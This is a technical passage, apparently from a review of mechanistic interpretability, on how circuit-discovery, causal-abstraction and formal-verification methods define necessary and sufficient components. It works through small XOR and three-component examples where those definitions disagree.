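Both candidate algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, each in more than one way. An IIA of 1 therefore doesn't show that the network runs one algorithm rather than the other, or that a variable is located only at the site the researcher tested.

The count of 85 circuits is less striking than it looks because the search kept every circuit that worked, not just the smallest ones. Some of the 85 are probably another circuit plus parts that do no harm. The different algorithms are harder to dismiss because they are conflicting descriptions of the network's intermediate steps.

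The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

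Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently. Larger models might therefore have fewer explanations for each behavior, though researchers have found several working circuits for the same behavior in language models.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final part. The whole network has at least that many if the first part has any valid circuit.

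### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues argue that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each one lets researchers predict or control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points.

This reply works better for sufficiency than for necessity. Two circuits can both be sufficient, just as either input can turn on an OR gate. But a researcher who calls a component necessary because it belongs to a working circuit has to rule out other working circuits that lack it. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs also has to rule out alternatives, because the algorithms in the XOR example cannot all correctly describe the network's intermediate steps.

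In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify every omission with a causal test. They attribute the first requirement to causal abstraction, but the 2025 definition allows the high-level model to ignore some variables, so their proposal would need a stricter definition.

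### Alignments that do too much of the work

A network may spread a variable across several neurons, so that no single neuron holds it. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons store two bits with the axes rotated by 20 degrees. The bits (1, 0) become the activations (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94). Copying one neuron mixes up the bits. Rotating the activations back, copying one coordinate and then restoring the rotation changes one bit without affecting the other. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation.

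The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the researcher to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under five assumptions, that if any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that copy activations from other runs.

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
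- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough transformation can compute any variable in any algorithm and place it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse transformation can produce activations that lead to the required output. The site then passes the test even if the network never computed the variable.

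Such transformations can also be learned in practice. In one experiment, they were trained on randomly initialized Pythia language models to test a simple algorithm for the IOI task, with one variable that records the order of the names. The IIA was 100%, although the untrained models couldn't do the task. It was over 80% in an untrained network for a version of the task of comparing two pairs.

These results weaken claims of necessity as well as sufficiency. An interchange intervention is evidence that a site is necessary when changing that site alone changes the output as predicted. But if the transformation can be trained to yield whatever activations produce that output, the change may result from the training rather than from how the network normally uses the site.

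### Restricting the alignment

The obvious response is to allow only simple transformations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a complex transformation had nearly perfect IIA before training began and throughout training. The IIA of a linear transformation rose roughly in step with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end. A linear alignment can therefore still provide evidence about what a network has learned, especially if the researcher also tests it on an untrained copy.

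But allowing only linear alignments makes failures harder to interpret. In the network trained to compare pairs, linear alignments worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones for two of the three algorithms tested, while nonlinear alignments worked almost perfectly in every layer for those two. A researcher who used only linear alignments might conclude that the third layer isn't sufficient to carry the variables, when it might store them in another form.

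Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simple and complex transformations. Researchers had earlier debated the same problem for probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations. Their proposals included measuring how much a probe could memorize and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but none settled the debate.

Geiger and colleagues are reluctant to restrict the theory to linear transformations, because some networks may store information nonlinearly. They prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Sutter and colleagues show that IIA alone can't refute such a hypothesis if the transformation is unrestricted. The disagreement is partly about where the restriction belongs. The theory can allow every transformation, but researchers need to limit the transformations before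 they run an experiment.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) takes an axiomatic approach inspired by program analysis. Some of its axioms require the interpretation to approximately match the network's computation at each step. Others require the output to stay approximately the same when the interpretation's version of a step replaces the network's own. An interpretation that gives the right final answer can therefore still fail if it describes an intermediate step incorrectly.

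## How do logic and formal verification define the two terms?

Computer scientists first defined necessity and sufficiency in logical terms for the inputs of classifiers, then applied the definitions to the components inside a network. The version for inputs is easier to follow.

### Sufficient reasons for a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software accepts or rejects papers. It might explain a rejection by saying that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that it rejects every such paper whatever else is in it. Those two features are a *sufficient reason* for the decision. In general, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for a classifier M's decision on an input x if

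M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.

The set of all features always meets this definition, so the interesting sufficient reasons are the minimal ones, from which no feature can be dropped.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature *necessary* if it belongs to every minimal sufficient reason for a classifier's output, and *relevant* if it belongs to at least one. They use a classifier with four features that outputs 1 if x₁ = x₂ = 1, if x₁ = x₄ = 1 or if x₃ = x₄ = 1, and otherwise outputs 0. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, because holding either pair at 0 blocks all three ways of getting a 1. Feature 1 is therefore necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is neither.

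Some decisions have no necessary features. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever at least two of its first three features are 1. If all three are 1, then any two of them are a sufficient reason for the output, and none of the three is necessary.

Huang and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not a sufficient reason, so one test is enough to check whether it is necessary. The proof relies on the fact that adding a feature to a sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient, since fewer inputs then have to give the same output. In circuits, however, adding a component to a sufficient set can make it insufficient.

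The same literature also uses "necessary" in a second sense. In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023), a *necessary reason* is a minimal set of features that would flip the decision if they changed in the right way. The four-feature classifier has two necessary reasons, {1} and {3, 4}, although neither 3 nor 4 is a necessary feature.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines the *complete reason* for a decision as all of its sufficient reasons joined with "or". In the example, this is "x₁ = 0, and either x₃ = 0 or x₄ = 0". The complete reason is both necessary and sufficient for the decision on that input, but it is a condition containing "or" rather than a list of features.

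These definitions all concern a single decision, but Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks which features a system needs to get every decision right. If every combination of feature values can occur, there is one smallest sufficient set, and it contains exactly the features that ever affect the output. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several minimal sufficient sets. For example, if two features can only take the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), and these require different outputs, either feature is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

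The range of inputs also matters in practice. Simas tested a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its predictions on 510 test inputs, but 15 were needed to reproduce them on all possible combinations.

### Sufficient and necessary circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply these ideas to the neurons of multilayer perceptrons. Write C(x) for the output when only the neurons in circuit C remain and the network receives input x. Removing the others has the same effect as zero ablation. A circuit is

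- *locally sufficient* if C(x) = M(x) for a given input x, or for each of a finite set of inputs
- *globally sufficient* if C(x) = M(x) for every possible input.

Unlike a faithfulness score, this leaves no room for averages.

Adolfi and colleagues describe a necessary circuit in two ways that don't quite match. A diagram shows it as the set of neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits have in common, while their formal definition allows any set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

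The difference appears when components are redundant. In the earlier example, a behavior needs A together with either B₁ or B₂. The minimal sufficient circuits are {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}, which share only A. Under the formal definition, {B₁, B₂} is also a necessary circuit, because every sufficient circuit contains B₁ or B₂. In an OR circuit with two active inputs, the minimal sufficient circuits share nothing, but the two inputs together are a necessary circuit.

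The formal definition is more useful here because it can express that a behavior needs at least one member of a group. Its drawback is that any circuit containing a necessary circuit is also necessary, even the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask for a necessary circuit of at most a given size.

Ablation is defined separately, as finding neurons whose removal from the intact network changes its output. Removing a necessary circuit always changes the output, and it also disables every smaller sufficient circuit. But removing a set of neurons can change the output even if the set is not a necessary circuit.

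### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate different kinds of minimality with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs when the removed components are set to 0.

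| Grade | What it requires besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | {v₁} |

The grades are ordered from weakest to strongest. The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, but it isn't locally minimal because v₆ does nothing. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is both quasi-minimal and locally minimal, since removing any one of the five leaves something uncanceled, although Hadad and colleagues give it as their example of one that is only quasi-minimal.

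In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₂ leaves v₃ uncanceled and makes the output wrong, but v₁ alone gives the correct output. Subset-minimality solves this problem, which Niels and Iván found with two constant nodes that cancel. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is weaker than local minimality because it also accepts a component that matters only after others have been removed.

A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit. The XOR network has five: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. No component is in all five, so none is necessary in the sense of belonging to every faithful circuit. The smallest sets that share a component with each of the five are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}.

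In an ablation experiment, five of the six components would instead count as necessary, because removing any one of the first five from the full network makes its output wrong.

### Monotone faithfulness

The two answers can differ because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, the circuit {v₁} outputs x₂, but {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ XOR x₂. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness *monotone* if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

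If faithfulness is monotone, single ablations identify the necessary components correctly:

a component c belongs to every faithful circuit if and only if removing c from the whole network breaks faithfulness.

To prove this, first suppose that c belongs to every faithful circuit. The network without c is a circuit that lacks c, so it can't be faithful. Now suppose that removing c breaks faithfulness, but that some faithful circuit C lacks c. The network without c contains all of C, so by monotonicity it is faithful, which contradicts the assumption that removing c breaks faithfulness.

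Only the second half of the proof uses monotonicity, so a harmless ablation always shows that some faithful circuit omits the component. If faithfulness is monotone, a harmful ablation shows that every faithful circuit contains the component, but this doesn't hold in general. For example, removing v₁ breaks the XOR network, yet {v₂, v₄} is faithful without it. Both halves require the ablation to use the same replacement values, inputs and threshold as the test of faithfulness.

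This result partly supports using ablation when components are redundant. When both inputs of an OR circuit are on, ablating just one doesn't change the output, which correctly suggests that neither input belongs to every faithful circuit. But the behavior still needs at least one of them.

Faithfulness isn't always monotone in language models. Wang and colleagues' cruder IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, while their full circuit, which contains it, had a gap of 0.46. With a cutoff of 0.2, only the smaller circuit is faithful. So even if ablating a head in GPT-2 is harmful, that alone can't establish that every faithful circuit needs the head.

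Monotonicity also makes minimal circuits easier to find. If faithfulness is monotone, a greedy search that tests components one by one, as ACDC does, always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Otherwise, the search can stop before reaching one. On the XOR network, it removes v₆ and then stops because removing any other single component would make the circuit unfaithful.

### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a *blocking set* if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. A blocking set is the same as a necessary circuit in Adolfi and colleagues' formal sense. If faithfulness is monotone, a set is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the whole network breaks faithfulness. The result about single components is the case where the blocking set has one member.

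Circuits and blocking sets then determine each other:

- The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that overlaps every blocking set.
- The smallest blocking set is the smallest set that overlaps every faithful circuit.

In the example with A, B₁ and B₂, the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B₁, B₂}. Any set that overlaps both must contain A and at least one of the other two, which is what the behavior requires. In the other direction, {A} is the smallest set that overlaps both {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}. The four-feature classifier has the same structure, with feature 1 corresponding to A and features 3 and 4 to B₁ and B₂.

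A researcher who knows every way to break a behavior can work out the smallest circuit that produces it. Hadad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that removes single components from the network, then pairs, then larger groups, and records which removals break faithfulness. After each round, it computes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every recorded group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set is itself faithful, it is a smallest possible circuit.

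In the example, the algorithm first tests single components and records only {A}. This shows that a circuit needs at least one component, although {A} itself isn't a faithful circuit. The algorithm then tests pairs, adds {B₁, B₂}, and finds a circuit with two components.

The algorithm can give a badly wrong answer if faithfulness isn't monotone. In the XOR network, removing any one of five components breaks the output, so the algorithm would give a lower bound of five components for a faithful circuit, even though {v₁} is faithful and has only one.

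### Certified circuits

A circuit can match its network on every input a researcher tries and still fail to match it on inputs very close to those. Suppose a network computes x + 10·max(0, x − 0.5), and a circuit leaves out the second term. The two agree at x = 0.5, but at x = 0.51 they differ by 0.1, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

Verification software can rule out such failures over a continuous range of inputs. It proves that a network's output stays within given limits, finds an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues connect a copy of the circuit to the full network and use the verifier to check the difference between their outputs. They define two guarantees, writing f for the network's output, f_C for the circuit's output and δ for the tolerance.

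- An *input-robust* circuit satisfies |f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs. The circuit's complement stays at fixed values, such as zero.
- A *patching-robust* circuit satisfies |f_C(x; complement from z) − f(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen input x and every z within the range. The complement takes the activations it would have on z.

They tested both on four small vision models. One recognizes handwritten digits, one recognizes traffic signs, one recognizes objects in photographs, and one helps steer an aircraft along a runway. The components were neurons in the digit model and filters (units that look for one pattern across an image) in the others. Each circuit usually covered three images. They ran the greedy search with zero ablation, with mean ablation and with the verifier, then checked whether the resulting circuits were patching-robust.

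| Model | Robust circuits, zero ablation | Robust circuits, mean ablation | Average size of certified circuits | Average time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 neurons | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 filters | 48 minutes |
| Photographs | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 filters | 90 minutes |
| Runway | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 filters | 3 minutes |

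All the certified circuits were robust, because the search removed a component only when the verifier had proved the removal safe. The ordinary searches took less than a second. The percentages for zero and mean ablation exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of cases for photographs and 12% for digits.

Results for input-robustness were worse, with between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits from an ordinary search passing, depending on the model. Certified circuits needed only about one to three more components on average. But the pass rate depends heavily on the criterion. For digits, 19.2% of ordinary circuits kept the right answer's logit within the tolerance over the whole range, but 73.0% passed when the right answer only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up.

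### How strong is the patching guarantee?

Patching-robustness is a weaker kind of sufficiency than its name suggests. In the main digit experiment, the range covers images that differ from the original by at most 0.01 at each pixel, so the complement receives activations from almost the same image and still carries most of its usual information about the digit. If the range shrinks to the original image alone, the complement keeps its normal activations and every circuit passes, even an empty one. In a related experiment, Hadad and colleagues once got an empty circuit and excluded it.

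A wider range also produced larger circuits. The certified digit circuits averaged 11.3 neurons with a limit of 0.005 per pixel and 23.2 with a limit of 0.05. At the larger limit, only 1.2% of the circuits from zero or mean ablation were robust. A patching-robust circuit contains the components in which a small disturbance could matter, but it may not be able to recognize a digit if the rest of the network carries no information about the image. The input-robust circuits provide better evidence of that ability, because the rest of the network is set to zero.

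Hadad and colleagues also prove that faithfulness is monotone if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust and the range for patching includes the range for inputs. The proof also requires that any activations possible in one part of the network can occur together with any activations possible in another part.

The XOR network shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the complement takes its activations from a second input instead of being set to 0. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, because v₂ and v₃ both come from the second input and still cancel. Adding v₂ to the circuit makes it unfaithful, because v₂ now comes from the first input and v₃ from the second, so they can fail to cancel. The condition excludes this network because v₂ and v₃ always have the same value.

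It also excludes most others. In a layered network, the activations in the first layer determine those in the second, so first-layer activations from one image can't normally occur with second-layer activations from another, unless the second layer is constant over the whole range. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to circuits that span several layers, as they could in all four of these vision models. Faithfulness might still be monotone for such circuits, but this would need a separate argument.

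In the experiment on minimality, the researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the digit model, using 50 single images. The 34 neurons form 6,579 sets of up to three, and testing each one requires a proof. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the blocking sets, and some circuits from the greedy search matched it. Those circuits are the smallest possible if faithfulness is monotone in this model.

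*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, that a circuit is stable under changes to the dataset used to find it. The method repeatedly deletes random parts of the dataset, keeps the components that the search selects often enough, and abstains on borderline ones. The resulting circuits were very stable across 40 random seeds and 100 classes of images. A stable circuit is less likely to be an accident of sampling, but it can still be insufficient.

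### Which questions are hard to answer?

Verification is slow partly because the underlying problems are hard. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a huge class of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Adolfi and colleagues classify questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons as follows.

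| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons or fewer overlap every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Is the output safe from every removal of up to k neurons in a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
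| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | Efficient | Open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check. For example, a researcher can check a small circuit on one input by running it. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is easy to check. The global version of the first question belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means covering every possible input.

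The proof for sufficient circuits starts from the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons for both people are present. For k = 3, the output turns on only if at least three pair neurons fire. A sufficient circuit of eight neurons (the input, the output, three people and three pairs) then exists exactly when three people all know one another. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

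Small necessary circuits are hard to find because a network can have several redundant ways to produce the same behavior. The proof uses a network whose output is an OR of several ANDs, each of which can produce the behavior on its own. Finding a few neurons that disable every AND is equivalent to finding a small set that overlaps every set in a list, which is NP-hard.

Even approximating the smallest circuit is hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. For necessary circuits, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed multiple of the smallest size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks.

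Similar results hold for input features. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons but easy for a perceptron with no hidden layers. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is already NP-hard with a single hidden layer. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that finding certain contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that can change a decision, is hard for neural networks even when the reasons need only be subset-minimal.

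The shortcut for necessary features requires only one test, but that test covers every value the feature could take in combination with the rest, and it is still hard to carry out for some models. Simas proves that checking whether a system can do without even one input is coNP-complete when a compact circuit describes the system. Testing whether a component is necessary over all inputs can be hard in the same way, since a single ablation can require a proof about every input.

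### Why quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find

The whole network reproduces its own output and an empty circuit doesn't, so if a researcher removes components one by one, in any order, the circuit must stop working at some step. A binary search can find such a step. It removes the first half of the components in that order, then restores some if the output has changed or removes more if it hasn't, halving the range of possible steps with each test. For 350,208 neurons, the largest number in Li and Subramani's comparison, this takes about 19 tests.

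The resulting circuit works on the chosen input and contains one component known to be essential to it, but the other components may all be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this is why search algorithms such as ACDC often produce interesting circuits even though finding small sufficient ones is hard. They think it also helps explain why the circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

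### What worst-case results leave open

Hardness results describe the most difficult cases, such as networks built to encode a puzzle about acquaintances. Trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, redundancy might help because a search is more likely to find a working circuit when there are many, but it also leaves the researcher with several competing explanations.

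Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easy in this way, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with one another. These failures are weak evidence of computational hardness, because even in a network of six components, the choice of replacement value can cause the same failures, and so can components that cancel each other out.

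Some hard problems are also manageable in practice. Researchers can translate the NP-complete questions into a standard logic problem that has good solvers, and Hadad and colleagues use a similar solver to find the smallest set that overlaps each of their blocking sets. Researchers can also test a small group of components for redundancy. GPT-2 small's eight known backup heads have only 255 non-empty subsets, so a researcher could ablate every subset on a given prompt.

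The theorems in the table concern multilayer perceptrons and exact agreement between the circuit's output and the network's. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much easier the questions become if the outputs only have to be close. Running a published circuit on a prompt is easy, but proving that it works on every input, or that no smaller circuit would work, is hard. The theorems are therefore not evidence against any particular published circuit.

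## Do the definitions agree on one small network?

A network with three components is enough to make the definitions disagree. Its input x is 0 or 1, equally often, and it computes

P = x

B = x(1 − P)

K = 1

output = 1 if P + B + K is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.

P is the primary component, B is a backup that turns on only if P fails, and K is a constant. The behavior to explain is that the output always equals x.

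| x | P | B | K | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

As long as K stays at 1, the output is P OR B, as in the earlier backup circuit.

### Changing one component

The table shows what happens when a researcher overwrites a single component and lets the others respond.

| Change | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P to zero | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, output 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, output 1 |
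| B to zero | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, output 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, output 1 |
| K to zero | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, output 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, output 0 (wrong) |
| P to its mean, 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5, output 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, output 1 |
| P to its value on the other input | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, output 1 (wrong) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, output 1 |

B and K have the same value on both inputs, so mean ablation, resampling and counterfactual patches leave them unchanged. Only K is necessary under zero ablation, and no component is necessary under mean ablation. Wang and colleagues chose means over zeros partly because later nodes may rely on a component's average activation as a fixed bias, which K supplies here.

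A counterfactual patch of P changes the output when x is 0 but not when x is 1, because B takes over only when x is 1. If 1 is the clean input, P passes the sufficiency test (denoising) and fails the necessity test (noising). Resampling gives P the other input's value half the time, so the output is wrong in a quarter of runs.

Whether P counts as necessary under mean ablation depends on how the network responds to a sum that it never produces on its own. In the intact network the sum is always 1 or 2, so lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1.5 wouldn't change any output. It wouldn't change the results of zero ablation or patching either, since those sums are also whole numbers. But mean ablation sets P to 0.5, which makes the sum 1.5 when x is 0. With the lower cutoff, that sum would turn the output on, and P would count as necessary.

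### All eight subcircuits

Three components have eight subsets, few enough to test them all. The next table shows how often the output equals x when the researcher keeps the listed components and ablates the rest.

| Components kept | Rest set to zero | Rest set to means | Rest resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| P | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| K | 50% | 50% | 50% |
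| P, B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| P, K | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, K | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| P, B, K | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When components outside the circuit are set to zero, the output can reach 1 only if K is in the circuit, because P and B never add up to more than 1. The circuit must also contain either P or B. If the circuit is {B, K}, P is 0, so B equals x and the sum is x + 1.

When components outside the circuit are set to their means, K stays at 1 even if it isn't in the circuit. {P} works, with sums of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 when x is 0 and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 when x is 1. {B} also works, with sums of 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 for the same inputs. Under resampling, {B} fails when x is 0 and the value drawn for P is 1, which happens in a quarter of runs.

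If a circuit counts as sufficient only at 100%, the minimal circuits and blocking sets are as follows.

| Rest of the network | Minimal sufficient circuits | Shared by all of them | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | {P, K} and {B, K} | K | {K} and {P, B} |
| Means | {P} and {B} | Nothing | {P, B} |
| Resampled | {P} | P | {P} |

The three ablation methods produce different results for which component is necessary: K, none and P. The circuits also depend on the accuracy cutoff. If 75% were enough, resampling would give the same circuits as mean ablation.

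For any one method, though, ablating single components and comparing sufficient circuits give the same answer. Hadad and colleagues prove this for monotone faithfulness, and faithfulness is monotone in all three columns because adding a component to a circuit with 100% accuracy never lowers its accuracy. Under zeros and means, {P, B} is also a blocking set, so the network needs at least one of the two.

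With zero ablation, {P, K} passes the newer completeness test but fails Wang and colleagues' original one because it lacks the backup B. The whole network passes both completeness tests and Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but it isn't subset-minimal, because {P, K} works without B.

### The cause of a particular output

To apply Halpern's modified definition, suppose the event is that the output is 1 when x is 1.

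- P is a cause. With B held at its actual value of 0, setting P to 0 gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the output turns off.
- K is a cause only if the model lets it take a lower value. Setting it to 0 gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, which turns the output off. Halpern's definition requires the modeler to list each variable's possible values, and if the list for K contains only 1, there is no alternative to test.
- B is not a cause. It was already 0, and setting it to 1 gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which leaves the output on.

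The result for B changes if the event is instead that the output is 0 when x is 0. Setting B to 1 gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and turns the output on, so B's being off is a cause of this event. P's being off is also a cause, because setting P to 1 gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. But B can't be 1 when x is 0 unless someone overwrites it, so a researcher who excludes abnormal situations, as Halpern suggests for other examples, could deny that B's being off is a cause.

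### The location of a variable

For causal abstraction, suppose the high-level model has one variable, which equals x, and the model outputs that variable. An interchange intervention should then make the output match the source input. The table lists the output for every pair of inputs.

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Copy P | Copy B | Copy P and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
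| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | | 3/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |

When the researcher copies P alone from source 0 into base 1, B turns on and the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Copying B as well freezes it at 0, which lowers the sum to 1. Copying K never changes anything, so K's accuracy is 2/4, the same as B's.

### The verdicts and the choices behind them

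| Test | P | B | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Mean ablation | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Resample ablation | Necessary, with errors in a quarter of runs | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Counterfactual patch | Changes the output only when x = 0 | No effect | No effect |
| In every sufficient circuit, rest at zero | No | No | Yes |
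| In every sufficient circuit, rest at means | No | No | No |
| Halpern's definition, output 1 at x = 1 | Cause | Not a cause | Cause if it can take a lower value |
| Interchange accuracy | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

The disagreement about K comes entirely from the choice of replacement value. Halpern's definition also involves this choice, in the list of values that K can take.

Zero ablation and Halpern's definition disagree about P because only Halpern's definition allows the researcher to hold B at 0. The two results of patching P differ because of the input.

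B belongs to a minimal sufficient circuit whether ablated components are set to zero or to their mean values, yet Halpern's definition excludes it as a cause of the output of 1. The circuit result describes what B can do when P is ablated, while Halpern's definition concerns what produced the output in the intact network.

The pair {P, B} has perfect interchange accuracy, but it gives the correct output only 50% of the time when all other components are set to zero. The results differ because interchange interventions leave K running.

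Some of the disagreement also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If P and B count as a single component with the output P + B, that output always equals x. Setting it to zero or to its mean of 0.5 makes the network's output wrong when x is 1, so the component is necessary under both methods. The two methods still give different results for K.

### Similar results in trained networks

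A series of LessWrong posts enumerates the subcircuits of a tiny network trained to compute XOR. One post, *poking and editing the circuits*, compares two subcircuits that reproduce the network's outputs about equally well. Setting nodes outside either subcircuit to values within their normal range had little effect, but setting them far outside that range broke every subcircuit. Similarly, {P} in the three-component network works as long as K has its normal value and fails when K is 0.

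The test that separates the candidates varies from network to network. In *comparing across possible worlds*, another post in the series, only the experiments on the rest of the network separated them. In this network, with x = 1 as the clean run and x = 0 as the corrupted run, {P} and {P, B} each pass the sufficiency test and both experiments on the rest of the network. Only the necessity test separates them, because corrupting P alone activates B.

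Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested real language models by selecting 12 MLP neurons for each question and intervening on all 4,096 subsets of them. When Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals of a country, setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, or with the average of those values, hardly changed the lead. The activations were nearly constant, with a usual size of about 2.5 and a typical difference from their average of 0.12. These neurons behave like K, and the comparison with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, since K also passes it.

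Yavuz also studied questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba, then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz patched in activations from a question whose answer is the intermediate step, here Simba, and counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred that step. Across three models, the full group of 12 neurons flipped the answer to 28 questions. For 17 of those questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

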